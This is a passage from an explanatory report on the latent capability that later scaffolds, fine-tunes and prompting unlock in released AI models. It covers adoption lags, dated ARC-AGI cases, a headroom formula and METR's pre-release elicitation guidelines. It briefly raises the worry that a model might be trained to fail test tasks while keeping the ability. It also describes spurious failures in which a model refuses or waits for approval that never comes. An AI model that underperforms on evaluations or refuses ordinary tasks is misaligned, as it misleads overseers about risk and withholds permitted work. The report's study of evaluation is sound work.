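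The discovery lag, counted from Sprague's motor, was about six years for group drive and at most ten for unit drive. Another six years passed before Crocker could report how much electric drive raised output. Unit drive became the most common arrangement only in the late 1910s and the 1920s, so it took at least twice as long to spread as to discover.

These dates are hard to apply to a fixed set of weights because motors kept improving while people learned how to use them. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, so it became attractive only when motors and current were cheap. The alternating-current motor, which was smaller, simpler and cheaper than Sprague's kind, went on sale in 1892, and large steam turbines later cut the price of electricity. The delay was therefore partly a wait for better equipment, not just for better ideas.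 The counterpart of latent capability would be what a factory could have achieved with 1885 motors and a 1925 floor plan, which nobody has measured.

The adoption shares also don't show how people used their motors. A mill that turned its old shafts with one large motor counted as fully electric. Nobody collected figures on the type of drive, so Devine had to date the spread of unit drive from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities.

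### Adoption lags in 166 countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied the spread of 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, cars, medical scanners and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average.

"Adopted" here means roughly that people in the country had begun to use the technology, even if few of them did. Good records of first use are rare, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the way use grew afterwards. Without the corrections for national income, their curve has the form

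y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of a country's use of the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so a curve that is still bending sharply points to a recent arrival. The first term, β₁, moves the whole curve up or down and depends on how heavily the country uses the technology. For steam and motor ships, which Comin and Hobijn date from an American patent of 1788, the curves imply that adoption began in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

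The method often fails. For almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, it dated the technology's arrival to more than ten years before its invention. Across the 836 combinations that gave plausible and precise results, the average lag was 47 years, slightly above the published figure of 45, and the median was 35. The standard deviation was 39 years, and differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular invention.

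Newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extends the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It reports an average lag of 41 years, but the lags vary enormously.

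| Technology | Start of the lag | What the researchers count | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882, first commercial power station | Electricity produced | 49 |
| Cars | 1885, first vehicle with a combustion engine | Cars in use | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954, first silicon solar cell | Electricity produced | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973, first computer with a microprocessor | Computers in use | 14 |
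| Electric cars | 1973, a General Motors prototype | Cars in use | 37 |
| Internet | 1983, introduction of its common protocol | People with access | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, first commercial service | People within range of a network | 2 |

Part of the fall in lags among recent technologies comes from limits in the data. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten annual figures for each country, and their data end in 2003. A country that first got the internet in 1998 could not enter the sample, so no lag for the internet could be much longer than ten years. The same kind of censoring shortens estimates of discovery lags for AI models. Censoring cannot explain the whole trend, because Comin and Hobijn found almost the same rate of decline among technologies from before 1950, which had decades to reach every country.

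The choice of starting date matters at least as much. Drivers in several cities used battery-powered cars around 1900, and counting from then would give electric cars a lag of more than a century. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) reports that the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. The comparison counts from the invention of the telegraph, but for AI it counts from the release of a finished product to people who already had phones and computers. Counting from the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958, would give AI a lag of more than sixty years too.

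### Arrival and depth of use

A technology can reach a country quickly but remain little used there for a long time. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, estimates arrival dates and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies. With the same approach, Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use a technology a little more than half as intensively as advanced ones, after accounting for when it arrived. For technologies invented before 1990, arrival lags in poor and rich countries converged, while the gap in intensity of use widened.

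Mobile networks seem to be an exception. By Fink and colleagues' measure, developing economies use 4G 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones. But the measure counts everyone within range of a signal, including people without a phone, so it is weak evidence of use.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person. Depth of use can also lag, measured as the number of years since the leading country was at the same level. In 1994, Vietnam reached the number of personal computers per person that the United States had in 1980, so its lag in use was 14 years, even though computers had already arrived there.

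None of these cross-country estimates measures how long people took to discover new uses for a technology. The estimates count a kilowatt-hour the same whether it lights a lamp or runs a redesigned factory, and a computer the same whether its owner types letters on it or manages a supply chain. In the terms used for AI models, the estimates measure part of the adoption lag but not the discovery lag.

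### The productivity J-curve

Productivity figures should rise once people have found good uses for a technology, but they can mislead in both directions. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows why measured productivity tends to be too low when a general-purpose technology is new and too high later.

Suppose a company's 100 employees make goods worth $20 million a year, and it moves ten of them to a project that redesigns its work around a new technology. Output falls to $18 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten employees have produced a better way of working, but national accounts mostly leave out such intangible investments. A few years later, the redesigned company makes goods worth $23 million. Statisticians record a 15 percent improvement over the starting point and treat it all as higher efficiency, although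 part of it is the return on the earlier project. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

The effect was considerable for earlier digital technology. The 2018 version of *The Productivity J-Curve* puts American productivity, adjusted for intangible investments, at 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware. The effects of AI were still small at the time, but growing.

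The theory explains a delay between spending on a technology and seeing the benefit in official statistics, but it does not show how long people took to find the best use. Under this theory, weak productivity growth in the first years could mean that a technology is less useful than people hoped, or that they are investing heavily in learning to use it. Economists can tell the two apart early on only if they also measure the investment.

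### How widely and how deeply people use AI

AI has spread very quickly when measured by its number of users. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 at least 700 million people, or about one in twelve worldwide, were using leading AI systems every week, and that adoption had been faster than for the personal computer. In some countries more than half of the population used AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably still below 10 percent.

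This resembles the older pattern of early arrival followed by very uneven use, except that arrival took days instead of decades. Chatbots could also spread more easily than personal computers, which each household or office had to buy, because anyone with a phone could try one for free.

A count of weekly users has the same weakness as the horsepower figures for factories. It counts someone who asks for a recipe on Sundays the same as someone who runs several agents all day. The sevenfold difference in reasoning between OpenAI's heavy and typical subscribers gives some idea of the range, though it covers only people who pay for one company's product. OpenAI's business customers named their own organisations' readiness as the main constraint, as the history of the electric motor would suggest. Many companies have given their employees a chatbot without changing any procedures, much as the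 early mills put a motor where the steam engine had been.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. Researchers can take up a new method within weeks. Product developers need longer because they have to find out through real use where the method fails. Adoption is slowest because it depends on changes in people's habits, organisations and the law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity.

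They think the limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good accuracy, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to test each new product for a long time, however well the underlying model scores on a medical benchmark.

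Narayanan and Kapoor also question the evidence for rapid adoption. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. That share is probably higher now, because the models of 2024 could not work alone for hours as current agents do. Still, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, adoption figures that ignore how much people use a tool make its spread look faster than it is.

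A 2023 survey of AI researchers gives only weak support for a very long delay between capability and adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. They explain that full automation also requires economic deployment, which would make the 69-year gap a forecast of diffusion. But the survey asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and told respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from asking about tasks in one question and whole occupations in the other. The researchers' estimate for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so the dates deserve little confidence.

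### The case for faster diffusion

The main cause of delay in David and Wright's account barely applies to AI. A factory owner who wanted unit drive had to write off a working plant, whereas a company can subscribe to a model and use it on the computers it already has. Electricity from large central power stations became cheap and widely available only about thirty years after the first factory motors. AI companies have sold access to models in central data centres from the beginning, and they can replace a model with a better one without most customers having to do anything.

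Fink and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. In their sample, mobile networks and the internet have the shortest lags. Among recent technologies, the longest lags belong to solar panels and electric cars, which need new equipment and infrastructure. Chatbots and coding agents are clearly closer to mobile networks and the internet. Robots, or AI that controls a power station, may spread more slowly, like solar panels and electric cars.

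AI can also do some of the complementary work that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, and it can help with its own installation more than any earlier general-purpose technology could. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company had to lend its customers motors and send engineers to install them, because few manufacturers knew how to benefit from them on their own. A language model can write the code that links it to a company's records, convert old files and draft training material for staff. In the theory-of-mind experiment reported in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, strong models built scaffolds that greatly improved weaker ones.

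That help shortens only some parts of the process. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce an AI system: 8 for writing and testing software, and 16 for contracts, security approval and retraining. If AI makes the software work ten times as fast, the total falls only to just under 17 months, because the other 16 months remain. AI may also speed up the paperwork, but somebody still has to accept responsibility for the system's mistakes, and doctors will want to watch it for a while before they trust it.

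### Which parts of the history apply

On this evidence, the history of electricity gives a reasonable idea of the obstacles AI faces, but it is a poor guide to how long they will last. Lags of several decades seem unlikely for work that people already do on computers, such as programming and translation, where little equipment needs replacing and errors are often easy to correct. Such lags are more plausible in medicine, law and heavy industry. Individuals can also adopt AI much faster than their employers, so surveys of workers and companies may produce very different results for the same office.

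Even a short adoption lag can outlast an AI model. Electric motors did not pose this problem, because a manufacturer could keep a motor for decades and move it when a better layout came along. A company that spends three years adopting a use first shown with a 2024 model will probably run it on a 2027 model. The older model's weights will then never be fully used unless they are open and somebody keeps running them.

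These lags also describe typical users, who are not the ones to watch for misuse. A criminal group does not need a safety board's approval or a training programme for thousands of employees, so it can act as soon as one capable member finds or copies a method. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks therefore offers little protection against misuse.

Electrification offers one rough comparison for how long it takes to discover new uses. Engineers took about ten years to get from a practical motor to the idea of putting a motor on every machine. Experiments were expensive because trying a new layout meant moving machines and stopping production. By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues needed about seven chip-hours for the training run that nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics competition. Ten years is probably far too long an estimate for uses that someone can try on a rented computer.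 It may be more realistic for uses that require a company to divide its work differently between people and machines, since managers can test such an arrangement only by reorganising a company around it.

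## Estimating how much a released model has yet to show

An estimate of a model's latent capability depends on how much later enhancements could add in total and how quickly people find them. Published compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) give a rough idea of the total. The best evidence for the speed is a handful of cases in which the dates of both the model's release and the later demonstration are known.

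### Nine cases with dates

The oldest case is step-by-step prompting. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, and Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published their paper on chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, about 20 months later. Their GPT-3 experiments used newer versions with some instruction training, so the lag applies to a generation of models rather than to one set of weights. Some users had probably asked for step-by-step answers before anyone wrote a paper about it.

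With GPT-4o, the lag was five weeks. OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024, and on 17 June *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reported that it could solve half of a sample of ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 5,000 programs per puzzle, showed it what the 12 most promising ones produced, and asked for about 3,000 corrected versions. He then submitted answers from programs that worked on all the examples. The project took him about six days. His first prompt, with 1,024 programs per puzzle, had solved 25 percent. Better prompts and more programs raised that to 37 percent, and the corrections raised it to 50 percent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives the method's score as 43 percent with 2,048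 programs per puzzle.

The reasoning fine-tunes of early 2025 that used little data took somewhat longer. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models in September 2024. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues published a fine-tune of one of these models on 1,000 examples. In April, Wang and colleagues published their work on training with a single problem.

Scaffolds for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, appeared within days of a model's release. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. By 5 December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a scaffold from the company Poetiq, in which the model checks and revises its solutions in a loop. The scaffold raised the model's score from 31 to 54 percent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on 19 February 2026, and eight days later the AI company Imbue (2026) reported that its scaffold had raised that model's score from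 88.1 to 95.1 percent, which removed more than half of the failures.

ARC-AGI-3, introduced in March 2026, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels the player clears and how many moves that takes compared with people new to the game. In May, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reported a score of 58 on the 25 public games for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released on 23 April. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026), scores 4.79 on the public games in ARC Prize's standard scaffold. By 13 July, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (*Tycho*, 2026) had raised this to 88.49 with a scaffold in which one copy of the model plays the game and can ask another copy to write a program that simulates it.

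The last case is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for training methods that make small open-weight models behave better. One was Gemma-2-2B, which Google had released two years earlier, at the end of July 2024. The agents trained it to be less willing to state falsehoods under pressure. This is a change in behaviour rather than a new skill, but someone could search for new skills in the same way.

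| Model | Release | Later demonstration | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Step-by-step prompting | 20 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Thousands of candidate programs per puzzle | 5 weeks |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | Training against deception | 24 months |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | September 2024 | Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples | 4 months |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | September 2024 | Reinforcement learning on one problem | 7 months |
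| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Loop of checking and revising | at most 17 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Imbue's scaffold | 8 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Writing programs that simulate a game | 1 to 5 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | The same, with a second copy as programmer | at most 46 days |

Across the nine cases, the median lag is about six and a half weeks and the mean is nearly seven months. Five of the cases come from one family of tests that attracts prize money and many hobbyists, so discoveries on less popular tasks probably take longer.

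### Only successes enter the record

People rarely publish failed attempts to improve a model. METR's small and statistically uncertain gain with GPT-4 is an exception, but it isn't in the table because there was no discovery to put a date on. A list of successes therefore shows how long discoveries took, but not how often people searched and found nothing, which would be the best evidence that a model had little left to unlock.

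Selection also affects the size of the gains. Lehmann and colleagues developed their scaffold partly on five of the 25 public games and ran each version only once with Opus 4.8. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes another scaffold, Kepler, which scored 100 on all the public games with Claude Opus 5. Those scores came from final replays after development on the same games, and an earlier perfect run was invalid because the game's source code had leaked. NVIDIA advertises an improvement from 30 to 100 percent for Opus 5, but the two figures come from different setups.

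A single run can also mislead. *When the harness decides success* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games with four versions of a scaffold, and found an average difference of 63 points between the first and last versions. Earlier runs had already shown a large difference on all four games. On one game, the model scored 18, 100, 18 and 100 across the four versions.

The starting score also matters, because some apparent discoveries only remove a handicap. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Opus 4.8 on the public games in Claude Code, where it scored 45.4. Their own scaffold raised the score to 86.1. Anyone using the standard product could therefore have gained about half of the increase from 4.79 to 86.1. *Twin* (2026) cites an OpenAI post on how two settings tripled the company's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

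The gains are still too large to dismiss as tuning to familiar games. On 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 in the standard scaffold. With the same weights, it scored 99.95 in a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests and shortened long conversations, according to figures that Lehmann and colleagues collected. The change took a few lines of code, and the second run cost $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the first.

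### Successors cut the search short

Researchers have little reason to keep working on a model once a better one is available. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 ten weeks after Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 six weeks after that. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Opus 4.8 led one prominent ranking for about a week before Claude Fable 5 passed it. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* ranks the model fourth of the 189 tracked at its release and 21st of 240 later in the year. Lehmann and colleagues used four newer models when they repeated their study in November. Nobody knows what another half-year of work on Opus 4.8 would have produced.

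GPT-4o is a clearer example because Greenblatt published an estimate of its untapped capability in June 2024. He imagined a team of three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing and permission to fine-tune the model. He gave them a 70 percent chance of getting GPT-4o past typical online workers on the harder ARC-AGI puzzles, and a 35 percent chance of reaching 85 percent. There was little reason to fund such a project after OpenAI announced o3 six months later, since o3 scored 87.5 percent on the first ARC-AGI test, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) recounts.

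The short median lag is nearly worthless as a measure of how fast latent capability runs out, because it mostly reflects how long people paid attention. Suppose a model has many small discoveries waiting, and people who kept looking would find half of those remaining every nine months, but everyone loses interest after three months. They will make about a fifth of the discoveries, with a median lag of 6.1 weeks. If finding half took three years, they would make only 6 percent of the discoveries, but the median lag would be 6.4 weeks. If it took three months, the median lag would be 5.4 weeks.

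The two long lags in the table support this reading. GPT-3 went nearly two years without a much better successor, and Gemma-2-2B has open weights, so researchers could return to it at any time.

### A simple model of what remains

Two researchers made an earlier attempt to forecast such gains, with support from SaferAI, which works on quantitative AI risk assessment. They extended the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how the compute-equivalent gain from enhancements grows over time. They argued that anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, or judging the damage if somebody stole them, has to allow for this growth. Their estimated rates were very rough, and they concluded that the data were insufficient and that forecasters needed new experiments, particularly on how well different enhancements combine and how much they help with dangerous tasks rather than an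 average task.

The data are not much better now. None of the nine cases has a CEG from a controlled experiment, and a jump from 4.79 to 88.49 in a game score has no obvious equivalent in training compute. The following calculation therefore uses illustrative inputs and is useful mainly for seeing which assumptions matter.

Let H be the total headroom at release, in powers of ten of CEG, so that H = 1 means a tenfold gain. Suppose people find half of what remains every h months. After t months, the headroom left is

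H × 2^(−t/h)

and the corresponding factor is 10 raised to that number. Take H = 1.5 and h = 9:

- At release, the factor is 10^1.5, or about 32.
- After six months, the headroom is 1.5 × 2^(−6/9) = 0.94, which is a factor of about 9.
- After a year, it is 1.5 × 2^(−12/9) = 0.60, a factor of about 4.
- After two years, it is 0.24, a factor of 1.7.

An H of 1.5 is at the top of the survey's typical range for a single technique. It would also fit a tenfold gain from further training and a threefold gain from a larger inference budget, if the two multiply. The next table gives the factor left after one year for other inputs.

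| Headroom at release | Half found every 3 months | Every 9 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (H = 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 32-fold (H = 1.5) | 1.2 | 4 | 11 |
| 316-fold (H = 2.5) | 1.4 | 10 | 59 |

The initial headroom, H, is the number people know least about. It matters a great deal if the search is slow, but hardly at all after a year of fast search.

The cases can rule out some combinations of H and h. If we took the median lag at face value, h would be about 1.5 months, and almost nothing would remain after a year. Step-by-step prompting could then hardly have helped GPT-3-era models 20 months after GPT-3 appeared. With H = 1.5 and h = 9, a factor of 2.1 would still have remained. That leaves room for the lower estimate of the gain from chain of thought, 1.2 to 2, but not for the survey's figure of more than 9. For a ninefold gain to be possible after 20 months,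 h would have to be about 31 months, or the headroom at release would have to be almost 30,000-fold.

Discoveries also arrive in jumps. Epoch AI's rough figure for the gain from reasoning training is tenfold, which is two-thirds of an H of 1.5. A model that gains this much from one fine-tune in its fifth month does not follow a smooth curve, so the formula makes more sense as an average over many models than as a forecast for any one of them.

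H has probably also changed between model generations. It falls when developers build enhancements into models before releasing them, and rises when newer models gain more from long runs and complicated scaffolds. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the second effect can still be large on unfamiliar tasks.

### Running out or carrying on

The formula assumes that discoveries slow down because the good ones run out, but they might keep arriving at a steady rate. In the worked example, people find an eightfold gain in the first year. The second year adds a 2.3-fold gain if discoveries slow down as assumed, for a total of 18-fold, or another eightfold gain if the rate stays steady, for a total of about 65-fold.

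These two cases are hard to tell apart with only a year of observations. After six months, the gains would be 3.6-fold under decay and 2.8-fold at a steady rate, and no existing estimate of CEG is precise enough to separate them. A second year of observations would show which case is right, but most researchers have stopped studying the model by then.

With a fixed list of techniques and a fixed budget, gains must eventually shrink, since a model cannot score above 100 percent. But gains could continue if the list and the budget keep growing. Newer models write better scaffolds and training examples, and falling prices make larger inference budgets affordable.

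The scores Zhang and colleagues collected show both patterns, with a stable limit on knowledge tests and a rising one in mathematics. But they warn that a new kind of training could raise the limit without more pre-training compute, so a flat stretch does not guarantee that the gains are over.

Retesting a small set of open-weight models 6, 12, 24 and 36 months after release would give better data. The tests would have to stay private and be hard enough that scores could keep rising, and each round would use the best enhancements known at the time. Recording the effort spent looking for new capabilities, including failed attempts, would be just as important. If half as many people work on a model in its second year and make half as many discoveries, the drop does not show that the model has few capabilities left to find. Tracking discoveries per hour of search or per dollar, rather than only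 by date, would show whether discoveries slowed because few capabilities remained or because fewer people were looking.

### Converting a gain into months of progress

A CEG becomes easier to interpret as the time that frontier developers would need to make the same improvement in new models. If effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently developers use it, grows by a factor of g each year, then

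months = 12 × ln(CEG) / ln(g)

A tenfold gain is worth about 15 months at g = 6 and 8 months at g = 30. For example, g would be 6 if each year training runs doubled in size and pre-training became three times as efficient. A g of 30 is near the middle of MIRI's range of 16 to 60 for the whole field.

MIRI's range already includes gains from post-training, so a forecaster can easily count those gains twice. Suppose a forecaster expects next year's models to be 30 times better in effective compute than this year's, expects another tenfold gain from enhancements that nobody has found yet, and multiplies the two to get 300. If a fivefold part of the 30 comes from those same enhancements, the correct product is 60. The formula gives the time until a new base model matches the enhanced old one if g excludes post-training, and the shorter time until the whole frontier matches it if g includes post-training.

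*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes this kind of conversion with a different measure. It tests how well models plan machine-learning experiments that a fixed coding agent carries out. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. A scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38. Frontier models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the scaffold was worth about 1.4 months of progress. The 95 percent interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped.

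Before December 2025, the doubling time was 14 months, and at that pace the same gain would have been worth six and a half months. The same headroom therefore equals fewer months of progress when the frontier moves faster. The estimate also depends on the measure. In the same experiments, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computation used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

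A more direct method is to measure how long it takes a newer model to reach the enhanced score without a special scaffold. Poetiq's 54 percent with Gemini 3 Pro was matched within days. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, within about a month of Gemini 3 Pro's release and at half of Poetiq's cost per puzzle. The scaffold therefore brought that score forward by about a month at most. For Opus 4.8, the wait has been much longer. On 22 November 2026, almost six months after its release, the best score in ARC Prize's standard scaffold was 81.2, by Claude Fable 5.2, still below the 88.49 that Opus 4.8 reached in July. The comparison favors the older model, because its score comes from the public games and the newer one's from the private games. Even so, the two cases differ much more than g = 6 and g = 30 do, which suggests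 that no single conversion rate works for every task.

### Adding the adoption lag

The formula describes what the most skilled users have found. Ordinary users follow later, and their delay adds to the discovery lag. In the simplest version, they are a fixed number of months behind.

With H = 1.5, h = 9 and an adoption lag of 12 months, the 32-fold headroom divides into three factors 18 months after release. Ordinary users have a 3.6-fold gain from the enhancements that somebody had demonstrated by month 6. Skilled users have a further 3.7-fold gain that has not yet spread, which is the capability overhang in OpenAI's sense. The remaining 2.4-fold gain is still latent, which is the overhang in Clark's sense. The two overhangs are of similar size in this example.

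A longer adoption lag increases only the second part. ARC Prize guessed in December 2025 that businesses would need another 5 to 10 years to absorb the technology available then, which is longer than most models last. The adoption lag therefore belongs in an estimate of a model's benefits, but usually not in an estimate of its misuse.

### When AI systems do the searching

Finding an enhancement mostly means having an idea, trying it and checking the score, and AI agents can now do all three. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one problem at a time, such as deception or flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip and posted the score to a shared leaderboard. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of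 a stronger model.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on proposals for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But anyone searching for an enhancement would use agents this way. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

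The agents needed at most two days to find their method, so the 24-month lag for Gemma-2-2B probably arose mostly because nobody had looked, or because nobody yet had agents good enough to look. When a search costs a few hundred dollars, more people can afford to run one on a model that is no longer popular.

Agents can also improve scaffolds. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 when a system automatically revised an agent's memory, tools and instructions. The *Tycho* project only partly automated this process. Its agents noted what had got in their way, such as missing software or confusing error reports, and the researchers decided which problems to act on.

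Automated search reduces h in the formula. If it doubles the pace of discovery, h falls from 9 months to 4.5, and people find the eightfold gain in six months instead of a year. Less then remains to be found at every later date, but the model becomes more capable sooner, possibly before anyone has prepared for it.

How far h will fall depends on the kind of discovery. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with less than half the experimental computation and at about a thirtieth of the cost. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most of the weaker ones adjusted a known recipe, most of the stronger ones combined known parts in a new way, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this may show only how little anybody invents in 40 hours of computing.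 Agents may therefore speed up the discovery of new combinations of existing techniques more than the discovery of rarer ideas, such as reasoning training.

Clear scores also help agents, and most real searches don't provide scores that clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Discovery lags may shorten more slowly for persuading people or running a laboratory, which don't provide a clear score the way programming, mathematics and many computer attacks do.

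Automated search may increase H as well as reduce h, because agents can use methods that were too laborious for people. Cheaper scaffolds can have a similar effect.

*PRO-LONG* (2026) gave agents little more than a searchable log of their own moves in ARC-AGI-3. These agents scored within 2 to 4 points of the best elaborate scaffolds while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer resources, so the same budget allows a longer search. Developers can run the same agents on a model before releasing it, which would leave fewer capabilities for outsiders to discover.

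## Testing before release and the margin left for later improvements

A developer usually has a few weeks to test a model before release, while outsiders may have years to improve it. The developer can look for the easier improvements itself and set its safety limits low enough to leave a margin for the rest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developers' policies, most of which define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without stronger safeguards. Companies base their precautions on test results, so if a test misses part of a model's ability, the company may release the model with too little protection.

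### Sorting failures by how easy they are to fix

In March 2024, the month of its experiment with GPT-4, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring testers to do all of it first. People who steal or download a model's weights can fine-tune them, and users of a hosted model will try many more prompts and tools than its testers did. METR also thought outside evaluators might worry that a developer had trained a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This deception is harder when testers actively try to improve the model.

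The tester first gives the model some basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. The tester then puts it in the best scaffold available, with at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way to handle tasks too long for the model to read at once. Finally, the tester reads the failed attempts and sorts them into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment in the final score |
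|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or waits for approval that nobody will give | The tester corrects every case |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | The failure stands |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | The tester corrects every case, or tries to cure the habit on practice tasks and lets any remaining failures stand |

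A spurious failure has little to do with a model's ability, and the same small fix works on almost any task. METR suggests two signs of one: an attentive person with no special knowledge could spot and correct the mistake, and the model keeps making it in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit that a little training would remove, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take has a real weakness. A tradeoff is easy to fix on any one task, but the fix may make the model worse at others. For example, an over-careful model that is told to hurry will make more mistakes on tasks that need care.

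METR keeps the practice tasks separate from the test tasks. On the practice tasks, the tester improves the model and scaffold until all the major types of failure are gone, or until the five biggest causes are fixed and new ones keep appearing. The tester must also try in good faith to fix the real failures on these tasks. On the test tasks, the tester corrects only spurious failures and any others they decided beforehand to correct.

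### How the corrections change a score

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section, attempts 50 test tasks and solves 15, a score of 30 percent. The tester reads the 35 failures and finds 10 spurious ones (6 refusals and 4 test software crashes), 7 tradeoffs and 18 real failures.

METR allows the tester to fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, to patch the problem and continue from there, or to count the attempt as a success. If the tester reruns the ten tasks and Heron solves six, its score rises to 21 out of 50, or 42 percent. If the tester counts all ten as successes, the score is 50 percent. If the tester also corrects tradeoffs by counting those seven as successes, the score is 64 percent.

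All three results follow the guidelines, yet a company that restricts its models at 50 percent would restrict Heron under only two of them. Counting a refusal as a success is quick and cautious, but it assumes that Heron could have done the task. Running the task again takes longer but gives a better estimate. METR at least requires the tester to choose how to treat tradeoffs while working on the practice tasks, so nobody can pick the convenient answer after seeing the results.

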